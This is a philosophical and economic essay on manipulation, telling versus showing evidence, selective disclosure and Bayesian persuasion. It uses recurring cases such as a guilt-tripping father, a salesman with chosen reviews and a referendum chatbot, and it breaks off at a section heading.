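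Noggle's encyclopedia entry raises a broader difficulty for both Gorin and Renzo. People have several kinds of reasons, and it isn't clear which ones count. The daughter may have a moral reason to visit her lonely parents and a selfish one to see her friends. Her father makes it harder for her to respond to the selfish reason and perhaps easier to respond to the moral one. Renzo could answer that she still acts for the wrong reason if she goes home only to stop feeling guilty. But guilt is often how people notice a moral reason.

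### Not caring whether the influence gives reasons

Klenk's criterion for manipulation, set out in his article "Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless", is the persuader's indifference. A manipulator uses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons for the audience to think, feel or act as he wishes. The colleague who praises the office worker on Fridays does so because praise gets his report written, and he would bring biscuits instead if they worked better. A persuader can be careless in this way without hiding anything or intending to make anyone's thinking worse.

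"Careless" seems an odd word for Iago, who takes great care to give Othello bad reasons. Klenk can reply that someone who wants to mislead is not trying to reveal good reasons, which is all his criterion requires. The interview suit is a harder case for him, as it was for Noggle, because few candidates consider whether their suit reveals a reason to hire them.

One of Cohen's cases against Gorin raises the opposite problem, a manipulator who cares. Michael advises Rachel to take a master's degree until the job market improves, and he does so because the advice is excellent. He plans to enrol too, but he knows that Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he keeps a straight face and a flat voice to hide his plan. Cohen thinks that Michael manipulates her. If so, Klenk's criterion is too narrow, because Michael wants above all for Rachel to see the reason to take the degree.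 Klenk might say that Michael merely stops a quirk of hers from getting in the way of good advice, and many readers would probably agree.

The criterion may also be hard to apply to software. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, objects that standard accounts of manipulation assume an intention or attitude that cannot be identified in many cases where algorithms choose what people see. Indifference is a weaker requirement than a plan to mislead, but it is still an attitude. One solution is to look for indifference in the people who designed or deployed the system.

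### Giving up on a definition

After reviewing these proposals, Cohen concludes that manipulation has no definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that people recognise it by its resemblance to clear cases, in which one person seems to operate another like a machine. The resemblance is stronger when the persuader gets inside someone's head, exploits a weakness, hides what he is doing, causes effects that the person doesn't want, or departs from what people would expect in the situation. None of these features is necessary. On this view, an open influence is less like the clear cases, but it can still be manipulation.

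Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation as such is not even pro tanto wrong, because no feature that could make it wrong, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case. Noggle disagrees with him about both the definition of manipulation and its ethics. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced a special issue in which Cohen and Noggle set out their views and reply to each other.

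Cohen's view fits the examples better than any of the definitions, partly because it excludes so little. On his view, two people can agree on every feature of what the father did and still have no way to settle whether he manipulated his daughter. The definitions at least show what their disagreement might be about.

### Verdicts on the four cases

The table applies the five criteria to the father, the salesman, the colleague and the chatbot. Most of the verdicts are inferences, because the philosophers were writing about other examples. For the chatbot, the relevant motives are those of the operator, meaning whoever set it up to argue for a Yes vote.

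| Criterion | Guilt trip | Salesman | Flattery | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure short of coercion | Yes: refusing makes her feel guilty | No: she can walk out | Hardly: refusing is a little awkward | No: she can close it |
| Falling short of ideals (Noggle) | Yes, if he thinks she has little to feel guilty about | Yes: he keeps her attention off the faults | Yes, if she gives in against her better judgement | Depends: does the operator think the arguments give a misleading picture? |
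| Not tracking reasons (Gorin) | Yes: the routine works whether or not she ought to come | Yes: he is after the commission | Yes: praise is no reason to do his report | Depends: why does the operator want her vote? |
| Interfering with responses to reasons (Renzo) | Probably: she cancels to stop feeling guilty | Yes: he withholds reasons against buying | Yes: he wants her to act for a poor reason | Depends: did the operator leave out the No case to stop her weighing it? |
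| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes: he says it because it works | Yes: he picks the reviews that sell | Yes: he praises her because it works | Depends: did the operator want to inform her or only to win her vote? |

Pressure differs from the other criteria because it clearly applies only to the father. The other criteria lead to different conclusions once the details change. Suppose the daughter really has neglected her parents for years and her father sincerely thinks she should feel bad about it. He is then no longer manipulating her on Noggle's account, but he still is on Klenk's if he would have said the same thing to a daughter who visited every week.

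Or suppose the salesman takes the bad reviews out of the drawer and puts them on the counter with the good ones. He no longer interferes with the customer's reasoning or directs her attention away from the faults, so Renzo and Noggle would not call this manipulation. Gorin still might, because the salesman is motivated by his commission and not by her need for a dishwasher. Klenk's answer would depend on whether he did it to help her choose or because he had heard that frank salesmen sell more.

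The voter can't learn from the notice in the chatbot's first message whether the operator believes the arguments, why he wants her vote, or why he left out the case for No. On every criterion except pressure, she would need to know at least one of these things to tell whether he is manipulating her.

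## The difference between showing evidence, telling and planting evidence

The salesman who keeps the bad reviews in his drawer hands the customer six good ones instead of praising the dishwasher himself. If he praised it, she would have to decide whether to believe a man on commission. With the reviews, she can believe the owners who wrote them, whatever she thinks of him. It is equally plain in both cases that he wants to sell her the machine, but this gives her much more reason to doubt his praise than to doubt the reviews.

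The philosopher Paul Grice explained this difference in *Meaning* (1957) while asking what it is for a person to mean something by what he does. For example, a bus conductor who rings the bell three times means that the bus is full. Spots mean measles in a different sense, since nobody means anything by them. Grice tests a series of answers on small invented cases, most of them about people who want to change what somebody believes.

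### The handkerchief, the head and the photograph

Grice first suggests that a person means something by an act if he intends it to make an audience believe something, but this would include planting evidence. Suppose a man leaves someone else's handkerchief near a murder scene so that the detective will think its owner did it. He intends the detective to form a belief, but he hasn't told the detective anything. His plan also depends on secrecy because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* points out, the detective would form a very different belief if he knew who had left the handkerchief there.

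Grice therefore adds that the persuader must want the audience to recognise his intention. This excludes the handkerchief but still lets in cases that aren't telling. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. He wants her to believe that John is dead, and no doubt he also wants her to recognise this intention. A child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is. A father leaves the china that his daughter has broken lying around for his wife to see. Grice says that these people are "deliberately and openly letting someone know" something, which is different from telling. Salome can see for herself that John is dead, so she doesn't need to take Herod's word for it.

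Grice compares two ways of letting Mr X know about his wife and Mr Y. He could show Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with her, or draw the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if Grice had left it in his room by accident. The drawing would do so only if Mr X took Grice to be informing him of something, rather than doodling or attempting art. Grice concludes that to mean something by an act is to intend it to affect an audience through their recognition of that intention.

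We can classify any attempt to change a belief by asking whether it would work just as well if the audience did not recognise the intention behind it. Presenting the photograph or the head would, so it counts as showing. Making a drawing or a plain statement counts as telling, because it would work less well without that recognition. Planting the handkerchief works only if the audience fails to recognise the intention.

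The same test applies to attempts to make people act. If Grice wants a greedy man to leave his room, he can throw a pound note out of the window, and the man will go after it whether or not he sees why Grice threw it. Grice can also point to the door, but that works only if the man understands that Grice wants him to leave. Likewise, a policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving at the driver.

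Facial expressions are harder to classify. An involuntary frown is evidence of displeasure, much as a photograph is evidence of what it shows. A deliberate frown may convince an onlooker just as well, but Grice thinks it does so only if the onlooker takes it as intended to convey displeasure. An onlooker who thought the person was rehearsing for a play would learn little from it. If the father who wants his daughter home for the New Year looks sad without meaning to, she sees how he feels. If he puts on the look for her to see, it is closer to a statement, and she can doubt it as she would a statement.

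### Recognition as a cause

Another of Grice's cases shows that recognising an intention can produce the intended effect in the wrong way. He imagines telling someone that whenever he grunts in a special way, he wants this person to blush. From then on, the person blushes whenever he recognises the grunt and the intention behind it. Grice intended this effect, but he doesn't think that the grunt means anything. For that, the effect has to be in some sense within the audience's control, so that recognising the intention is "a reason and not merely a cause". The person can't refuse to blush, whereas Mr X can decide that the man with the drawing is a malicious gossip and refuse to believe him.

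An audience may therefore understand exactly what a persuader is doing and still be responding to a cause rather than a reason. The daughter's guilt seems to fall between the two. It comes whether she wants it or not, as a blush does, but she can ask herself whether she has anything to feel guilty about. Grice has similar trouble classifying the offence a man takes when an acquaintance deliberately ignores him in the street. He writes that one cannot straightforwardly decide to be offended, although "one can refuse to be offended". If people can refuse to feel guilty in the same way, her father's routine is more like a remark than like the grunt.

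### Intent that is known and intent that is shared

The cases so far differ in whether the audience knows the persuader's aim. Strawson's *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts* (1964) describes a case in which the audience knows the aim but is still wrong about something important. Strawson uses letters in place of concrete details, so the details below are invented.

Ruth's friend Tom is about to rent a flat that Ruth knows gets damp every winter. It is June and the walls are dry, so she wets the plaster behind the wardrobe, where he is sure to look. Tom is watching her from the hall. Ruth has seen him in the mirror, but he doesn't know this. He saw her make the wet patch, so he won't take it as a sign of damp. But he can tell that she wants him to think the flat is damp, and he is confident that she wouldn't want this unless it were true. So he believes it, as Ruth intended.

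Ruth meets all of Grice's conditions. She intends Tom to believe that the flat is damp, she intends him to recognise this intention, and she intends the recognition to be his reason for believing it. Yet she hasn't told him that it is damp, and Tom doesn't think she is trying to, because he thinks he has caught her faking evidence. Strawson therefore adds a fourth condition, that the persuader must also intend the audience to recognise that he wants his intention recognised. Ruth doesn't meet it, because she wants Tom to keep thinking she hasn't noticed him.

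Strawson suspects that even four conditions may not be enough, and we can easily imagine a more elaborate case in which Ruth hides something one level further up. The philosopher Richard Moran instead requires that the two parties "know together" what they are doing. Lawlor (2019), in *Telling as Joint Action*, quotes this phrase and thinks the requirement may be too strict. In one of her examples, a dying woman confesses a crime to someone she dimly perceives in the room. He understands her, but she can't perceive his signals that he does. It would be strange to deny that she has told him.

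Whatever the exact condition is, an audience can know a persuader's intent without the two of them openly sharing that knowledge. Ruth's influence is open in the sense that Tom knows her aim, but she has never admitted it. If the flat stays dry all winter, he can hardly complain that she told him otherwise, and to complain at all he would have to admit that he had been spying on her. The father and the colleague who praises the office worker on Fridays keep a similar advantage as long as they don't say what they are doing.

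The chatbot that argues for a Yes vote on the congestion charge is different because it opens with a notice stating its aim. A voter could probably guess that aim from the arguments, but the notice also puts it on record. If the operator later described the chatbot as a neutral guide to the referendum, the voter could point to its first message.

### What a teller takes on

Grice identified telling by the speaker's intentions. Moran thinks this leaves out what the speaker commits himself to. His article *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) develops the philosopher Angus Ross's idea that telling someone something gives her a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. The teller offers an assurance, meaning he takes responsibility for the truth of what he says.

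Moran expanded the argument in a 2018 book, *The Exchange of Words*. In his review of it for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Peter Graham illustrates the difference with two men on a couch. If one gets up and walks to the fridge, obviously wanting another beer, his friend has evidence that there is beer in it, but no right to complain if the fridge is empty. If the man says "There's beer in the fridge," he gives his friend his word and a right to complain if there isn't any.

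Moran also has his own version of Grice's photograph example, which Boyer (2019) retells in *La parole donnée*. In Michelangelo Antonioni's film *Blow-Up* (1966), a photographer named Thomas enlarges a picture he took in a park and discovers that he has photographed a murder. A court could accept the enlargement as proof in its own right, even though Thomas didn't know what he was photographing. If he had drawn the scene instead, the court would have to believe him before accepting the drawing as proof. It would also be absurd to enlarge the drawing to look for something he hadn't put there.

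Moran (2005), in *Problems of Sincerity*, argues that what someone says or does can be evidence for a fact whether or not he realises it, whereas someone who gives his word must recognise what reason he is offering. This is why a liar can't excuse himself by saying that he merely provided evidence of his beliefs and let his audience draw its own conclusions. The salesman has a better claim to this excuse. He can say that the customer drew her own conclusions from what the owners wrote, although he chose which owners she would hear from.

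Taking responsibility adds something even when the audience already knows the speaker's state of mind. Moran gives the example of a man whose gratitude shows on his face. The person who helped him may have no doubt that he is grateful, but until he thanks her, she doesn't know whether he is willing to acknowledge it to her. This may be why it would matter to the daughter if her father admitted trying to make her feel guilty, even though she already knows he is.

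Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, holds a similar view and adds that refusing to take someone's word can slight them. Suppose a woman sees a man who obviously needs to know the time, and she tells him that it is noon. If he treats this as no reason at all to think that it is noon, he slights her, unless he has seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post and so distrusts only the watch. Someone can find a photograph or a set of reviews unconvincing without slighting anybody. A persuader who gives his word can therefore put some social pressure on an audience that would rather not call him a liar to his face.

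Moran accepts that people can state things without asking anyone to take their word for it. Someone who guides a student through a proof asserts each step, but the student can check the steps herself and needn't care whether the guide believes them. The chatbot's messages probably mix statements the voter can check this way with statements she has to take on trust. She can work through an argument that fewer cars on her road would shorten her commute, much as she would a proof. But if the next sentence says that a similar charge cut traffic by a fifth in another city, she has to take somebody's word for it. It isn't clear whose, because she doesn't know who runs the chatbot and has nobody to complain to if the figure is wrong.

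### Whether a word is worth anything without trust

The obvious objection to Moran is that taking responsibility for a claim doesn't make the speaker reliable. Nickel notes in *Assurance views of testimony* that a speaker who guarantees what he says may still be lying, careless or incompetent. His example is Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean whose fraud came to light in 2011. Colleagues and doctoral students who had no part in the fraud had believed many of his statements without checking them enough to notice anything wrong. They weren't foolish to believe him, since he was experienced, scientific journals had vetted his work, and he had a reputation to lose. Putriningrum similarly argues in *The Importance of Sincerity* that a speaker's assurance by itself gives only weak support. But if the audience also needs reasons to trust the speaker, those reasons may seem to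 justify the belief, with the assurance adding nothing.

Philosophers disagree about when people may believe what they are told. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, some think that a hearer needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, while others think that people may believe what they hear unless something indicates that it is false or unlikely to be true. The first view makes it hard to explain how small children learn anything from their parents, and the second seems to allow people to believe any anonymous blogger. The two views may differ little when the audience knows that the speaker is trying to persuade it, because a salesman's commission, for example, is a fairly good indication that his praise could be false.

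Moran replies that the speaker's reliability is a background condition. Petroff, in *Understanding that We're Getting Told*, quotes him as saying that it "only comes into play" once the audience understands what kind of speech act it is hearing. A weather forecaster may be honest and excellent at her job, but that doesn't help someone who can't tell whether "It'll pour tomorrow" was a forecast or a line from a play. Her reliability is useful only when she vouches for what she says. Petroff objects that people also need evidence to work out which act they are hearing. For instance, a woman who comes in from a blizzard covered in snow and says that it is a beautiful day is surely joking. This correction is fair, but it doesn't refute the main idea, and Petroff accepts that telling is more than giving evidence.

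Nickel describes another reply. Speakers know they may have to answer for what they say, so they take more care to have good grounds for it. Their audience can work this out and gains an extra reason to believe them. How good a reason it is depends on what the speaker stands to lose and whether he expects to be found out, though Stapel lied even with a great deal to lose.

The reply and the objection can be combined. Moran is right that someone who gives his word does something a photograph can't. But as Moran's critics point out, the audience then has to judge the speaker, partly by what it knows about his aims.

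### Misleading evidence and spoiled reasoning

The detective who finds the planted handkerchief may reason perfectly well, since a murderer could easily drop a handkerchief and there is no sign that anyone left it there on purpose. The detective is misled because the evidence is misleading. Cohen's drug company, by contrast, shows its customers no misleading evidence about its tranquillisers. It makes them blue so that they will seem stronger, and customers reason badly when they judge a pill by its colour.

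This contrast is the basis of an argument that some manipulation is not deception, even when it aims at a false belief. In the argument's strongest version, a persuader who exposes someone to misleading evidence that justifies her false belief deceives her without manipulating her, and one who compromises her reasoning manipulates her without deceiving her. Cohen took this side in 2018 when judging the case of the blue pills. Vladimir Krstić rejected the argument in 2024. If the argument were sound, the traditional definition of deception would be wrong, because that definition doesn't mention how the deceiver causes the false belief.

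Cases that combine the two methods seem to favour Krstić. Suppose the man who planted the handkerchief also telephones the detective all night, so that he will be too tired to wonder why a murderer would be so careless. The detective now reasons badly from misleading evidence. On the strict version of the argument, the calls make the act manipulation and therefore not deception. That can't be right, because the calls only made the deception more likely to succeed. A defender of the argument could say that there are two acts, one of each kind. But then the distinction is between methods, and it no longer shows that intentionally causing a false belief by impairing someone's reasoning isn't deception.

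The distinction between methods is still useful because the remedies are different. Better evidence would help the detective with the handkerchief, while a night's sleep would help the one with the telephone. The dishwasher customer's case is less clear. If she doesn't know that the salesman chose the reviews, she may reason well from a misleading sample. But if she knows that he is on commission and still takes the six reviews as typical, part of the fault is in her reasoning, and he may have done nothing to cause it.

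### What knowing the aim changes

Someone's motive for showing a genuine photograph makes little difference to what it proves. Mr X may discover that the man who brought it has wanted to break up Mr X's marriage for years, but the photograph still shows Mr Y. This assumes Mr X is sure the photograph is genuine. If he suspects a fake, he has to rely on the man's honesty, and the photograph is then little better as evidence than a drawing.

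Moran thinks that evidence can also lose its force when we know someone meant it to persuade us. If we learn that someone deliberately left a footprint or a cigarette butt to make us believe something, he argues, we will regard it as "fraudulent, or tainted evidence". But we don't usually distrust a statement just because the speaker wants us to believe it, so he concludes that statements are not ordinary evidence. Graham replies in his review that we distrust the footprint only because we imagine someone trying to frame an innocent man. A person can also produce evidence deliberately for our benefit. Grice's example of the pale child supports Graham, since the child wants his mother to see his pallor and she doesn't think it fraudulent for that reason. Few children can turn pale at will, and whether such evidence is suspect depends on whether the persuader could have made it himself.

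Knowing the aim behind a drawing or a statement can matter a great deal, depending on what the aim is. A speaker tells people something only if they recognise that he wants to inform them, so recognising this can't be the reason they become suspicious. They become suspicious when they think he would want them to believe it whether or not it was true. Tom believed Ruth because he was sure she wouldn't want him to think the flat was damp if it wasn't. The salesman would want the customer to think well of the dishwasher whether or not it was good, so his praise gives her almost no reason to believe it is.

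A photograph that someone has picked from many falls between these cases. Suppose the man followed Mrs X for a month, took four hundred photographs, and shows Mr X only one, in which Mr Y has his hand on her arm. It still proves that the hand was there at that moment, whatever the man's motives. But Mr X will probably want to know how his wife usually behaves with Mr Y, and the photograph is a poor guide to that because the man chose the worst one. If Mr X had come across it by accident, he could more reasonably have taken it as typical. To correct for this, he needs to know how the man decided which photographs to show and how many he had to choose from.

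The salesman's customer has the same problem. She can be confident that six owners like the dishwasher, but not that most owners do. If she makes a mistake, it will be treating the reviews as if she had found them herself. A selected photograph or review therefore works better on people who don't recognise the intention behind it. This makes it similar to the handkerchief, although nobody has faked the photograph or the review.

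## How far an audience that knows the aim can still be steered by true evidence

The customer in the dishwasher shop knows that the salesman wants her to buy, and every review he hands her is genuine. She can discount the reviews because he chose them, but even a careful reasoner would find it hard to know by how much.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, describes a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids the arguer to say anything false but lets him leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds carry blue stamps more often than empty ones. That is valid evidence, so it seems the listener has to become a little more confident, and a little more again with the next true fact. With enough facts to choose from, the arguer could make the listener believe almost anything.

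### Three heads

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could be nearly anything, depending on how that person chose which flips to report.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 70 per cent or 30 per cent of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it three times in front of an audience and gets three heads.

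1. The 70 per cent coin gives three heads with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343.
2. The 30 per cent coin gives three heads with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027.
3. The probability that this is the 70 per cent coin is therefore 0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93 per cent.

Suppose a persuader wants the audience to believe that a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. He flips it ten times in private and shows three heads whenever he gets at least three. The audience knows this, so it has to consider how likely he was to get at least three heads.

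1. With the 70 per cent coin, he has at least three heads 99.8 per cent of the time.
2. With the 30 per cent coin, he gets no heads 2.82 per cent of the time, one head 12.11 per cent and two heads 23.35 per cent. That leaves 61.72 per cent of the time when he has at least three.
3. The probability that this is the 70 per cent coin is 0.998 ÷ (0.998 + 0.617), or about 62 per cent.

The three heads are still real, but they are now much weaker evidence, because a persuader with the wrong coin could usually have produced them too, and the more often he flips, the weaker that evidence gets.

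| Flips made in private | Probability of the 70 per cent coin, once he shows three heads |
|---|---|
| 3 | 93% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 51% |

He might instead show every head he gets. If he flips ten times and shows only three heads, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability that the coin is the 70 per cent one falls to about 3 per cent.

An audience that knows only the persuader's aim knows that he wants to show heads. To judge how strong this evidence is, it also needs to know his selection rule (how he decides what to show) and how many flips he had to choose from. Without these, it might reasonably reach any of the conclusions in the table. If it takes the heads at face value, a persuader who holds the 30 per cent coin and flips it ten times can, without saying anything untrue, make it 93 per cent sure of something false in about 62 attempts out of 100.

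The dishwasher customer is in the same position. Six good reviews mean a lot if the shop has heard from six owners, and very little if it has heard from two hundred.

The Monty Hall problem works the same way. A game show contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. She sees the same empty room whatever rule the host follows, but Yudkowsky points out that whether she should switch to door 3 depends on what the host would have done otherwise. If he always opens a door with an empty room behind it, she should switch. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the door with the money, she should stay with door 1.

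### Discounting too much

Yudkowsky warns against ignoring one-sided evidence altogether, because people would then have an excuse to dismiss any argument they dislike. A blue stamp on the box is still evidence, and in the example with ten flips, the three heads still move a careful audience from 50 to 62 per cent. He adds that someone who already knows a dispute well has less to fear from a one-sided case, because she probably knows the best arguments on the other side. The danger is greatest for a person who is new to the subject and hears only one side.

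Yudkowsky had been harsher in the preceding post, *The Bottom Line*. There he compared the clever arguer with a "curious inquirer" who examines the boxes before writing down a conclusion, so that the conclusion depends on what is in them. The arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid him more. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, the blogger dkl9 (2023) replied that this overlooks how hard it is to argue well for something false. An arguer with ordinary resources often can't do it, so a convincing case is at least some evidence that he is right. Both can be correct, since Yudkowsky was writing about the conclusion and dkl9 about the case made for it. How strongly the case supports the conclusion depends on how often the arguer could have made an equally good one for the other box.

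When the arguer stops may matter as much as what he says. In a comment under the 2007 post, Yudkowsky wrote that a listener's estimate should rise steadily as the arguer makes his points and drop sharply when he says "Therefore", because the listener then knows that he has nothing more to add. In the coin example, if the persuader shows his heads one at a time and continues for as long as he has any, a careful audience's estimate rises to 51 per cent after the first, 54 after the second and 62 after the third. If he then says that this is all he has, the estimate falls to 3 per cent. Another commenter, "g", noted that listeners can learn something even earlier, because people rarely begin with their worst arguments.

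The chatbot that argues for the congestion charge may give the voter no such moment. It answers for as long as she keeps asking, so the conversation ends when she gets tired of it, and she can't work out from that how many good arguments there were.

### When silence counts against the persuader

The persuader with ten flips sometimes gets fewer than three heads, so he can't show the audience three. If the audience knows his rule, the probability it gives to the 70 per cent coin then falls to 0.4 per cent. In 1981 two economists argued that such suspicion could force persuaders to reveal everything.

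Suppose an independent laboratory grades every dishwasher from 1 to 5 and gives the shop a certificate. The salesman can show the certificate or hide it, but he can't forge one, and customers know that every machine has one. A salesman with a grade 5 machine will show the certificate. Customers will then assume that a machine without a certificate on display has a grade between 1 and 4, or 2.5 on average if all grades are equally common. That average underrates a grade 4 machine, so its salesman will show the certificate too. A hidden certificate now means a grade of 3 or lower, so the salesman with a grade 3 machine shows his, and then so does the salesman with a grade 2 machine. Only grade 1 certificates stay hidden, and customers can infer the grade from that.

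*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) give versions of this argument. In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product, and his commission rises with the quantity he sells. He may describe the data as precisely or vaguely as he likes, as long as what he says is true. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable. The salesman can then do no better than to disclose everything.

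On this argument, the buyer's knowledge of the salesman's aim protects her completely. But it needs several assumptions:

- The salesman can withhold information but can't misreport it, perhaps because he would have to demonstrate the product or because the law punishes false advertising.
- Disclosing costs him nothing.
- The buyer can tell when he is withholding something.
- Both of them know which information is good news for the salesman.
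- The buyer draws the sceptical conclusion, and the salesman expects her to.

The third assumption fails for the customer with the six reviews. She may suspect that the shop has others, but she can't check. If it has only six, she would be wrong to assume the worst.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar failure. A seller tests his goods, and the test is occasionally inconclusive. He announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether his silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Suppose that half of all machines are good and that one test in five is inconclusive. Out of 100 machines, 40 are good and have a result to prove it. The seller keeps quiet about the other 60, of which 50 are bad and 10 are good but had inconclusive tests. A careful buyer who hears nothing will therefore put the chance of a good machine at one in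 six. If the test always worked, she would put it at zero. The possibility of an inconclusive test helps the seller of a bad machine a little, even if he never claims that his test was inconclusive.

### Testing the sceptical audience

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the argument in the laboratory. They had people play a simple game in which a sender held private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act. They also asked both players what they believed about the other's behaviour. Under the instructions, players' cash earnings depended partly on their own decisions and partly on other people's. The instructions also explained both sides' incentives, so the receivers knew what the senders wanted.

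The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. If the disclosure argument were right about these players, the senders would have disclosed nearly everything. The senders who withheld more were generally those who expected it to work, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told.

This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that knowing the aim is enough to protect an audience. The receivers had all the information they needed to work out what silence meant, and the game was much simpler than buying a dishwasher. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes their mistake as partly ignoring the link between what a sender knows and what he chooses to disclose. It also notes that real sellers often know about several features of a product, whereas the senders in this experiment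 knew about only one.

Jin and colleagues add an important qualification, that the receivers lacked repeated feedback. People who keep finding out what was withheld may learn to be suspicious of silence. A buyer for a hotel chain probably gets such feedback, but someone who replaces her dishwasher every twelve years does not. A voter may never find out which arguments a campaign left out.

### Hearing the other side

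An audience that can't detect what one persuader leaves out might do better to listen to his opponent too. Yudkowsky describes this as the theory behind most legal processes. Between them, the prosecution and the defence have a motive to present every piece of evidence, and it is easier to find two biased people than one unbiased one. He thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes to choose between. Many real questions have more than two sides, and the answer may be one that neither party has any reason to look for.

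A second persuader can also leave the audience worse informed than it would have been with only one. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that this can happen when persuaders have to pay to disclose what they know, because under some conditions each reveals less when he expects the other to reveal more. For example, two campaigns might each leave it to the other to publish an expensive traffic study. If persuaders instead have to pay to conceal or falsify information, each reveals more when he expects the other to.

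### A prosecutor who conceals nothing

Unlike the persuaders discussed so far, who held something back, the persuader in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) must disclose every result but can choose which inquiries to make. In a later review of the field, Kamenica (2019) defined persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information. He assumed that the audience understands how the information is produced and responds to it rationally, which would make it very hard to trick.

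In the example, a prosecutor and a judge both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows exactly how his investigation works.

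Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everybody, because each defendant is probably innocent. If he investigates so well that no doubt remains, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. But he can get 60 convictions by deliberately making the investigation less accurate.

1. He chooses a test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and also three in seven of the innocent ones. As there are 70 innocent defendants, the test incriminates 30 of them.
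2. The judge sees 60 incriminating results and knows that half of them belong to innocent people. The chance that any one of these defendants is guilty is 50 per cent, which is just enough for her to convict.
3. The test clears the other 40 defendants. All of them are innocent, and she acquits them.

(Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts when the chances are exactly equal. If she wouldn't, the prosecutor could choose a test that incriminates 29 innocent people and settle for 59 convictions.)

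The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants even though she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent. Each conviction is reasonable given the evidence she has.

The judge's possible final beliefs, weighted by how often she reaches each, must average out to the belief she started with. Here she ends up at 50 per cent in 60 cases and at zero in 40, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Otherwise she could predict before the investigation which way it would move her, and a rational judge would have moved already. Since she convicts only when her belief is at least 0.5, convicting more than 60 per cent of defendants would push the average above 0.3, so no investigation can achieve more than that. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the average is the only constraint, since for any set of beliefs with the right average, some investigation would produce it.

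The same rule applies to the coin. The persuader with ten flips raises a careful audience's confidence to 62 per cent about four times in five, and otherwise it falls to 0.4 per cent. He can't move the average from 50 per cent, but he can arrange for the audience to become slightly more confident most of the time, at the risk of an occasional large drop.

This helps the prosecutor only because the judge has to say yes or no. If she imposed a fine in proportion to her belief in the defendant's guilt, the average fine would be the same whatever he investigated. But a verdict has a threshold, so the prosecutor gains whenever a result carries the judge over it, and loses nothing when a result makes her surer of an acquittal she would have given anyway. Buying a dishwasher and voting in a referendum have thresholds too. A campaign for the congestion charge can win if enough people end up just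 on the Yes side, even if its opponents think no better of the charge than before.

### How well the judge is protected

The investigation does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate. If she acquitted everybody without it, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With it, she is right about the 40 she acquits and the 30 guilty people she convicts, which also makes 70. She has no reason to refuse the information, but the prosecutor has designed the investigation so that only he benefits.

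She would do much better with a stricter standard. If she had to be 90 per cent sure before convicting, the prosecutor could get at most 33 convictions out of 100 cases, because 0.3 ÷ 0.9 is a third. To get them he would need a test that incriminates the 30 guilty defendants and only about three innocent ones, and her verdicts would be right in about 97 cases out of 100. The strict standard works because it forces him to investigate properly. It also requires her to acquit someone who is 80 per cent likely to be guilty, which may be hard when the case is in front of her, so it helps if the law binds her in advance. A shopper can do something similar by deciding before she goes in that she won't buy without seeing an independent test.

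Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that they make a strong assumption in supposing that the persuader can't distort or hide a result once he has it. They defend it with the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), under which a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. They also mention clinical trials, where researchers have to register the design before enrolling anybody, and tobacco companies, which commission outside studies and may find it costly to suppress the results. Where a persuader can't commit to reporting results fully and truthfully, the model still gives an upper limit on what he can gain from a rational audience.

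For AI systems, the model's weak point may be its assumption about the audience. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economist Tadepalli connects the model with worries about persuasive AI, but expects that defining the set of possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. The judge can learn how often a forensic test incriminates innocent people. To understand the chatbot equally well, the voter would have to know what it would have told her if the facts about the congestion charge had been different, which even its operator may not know. She is more like someone who sees three heads without knowing how many times the coin was flipped.

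### Whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge

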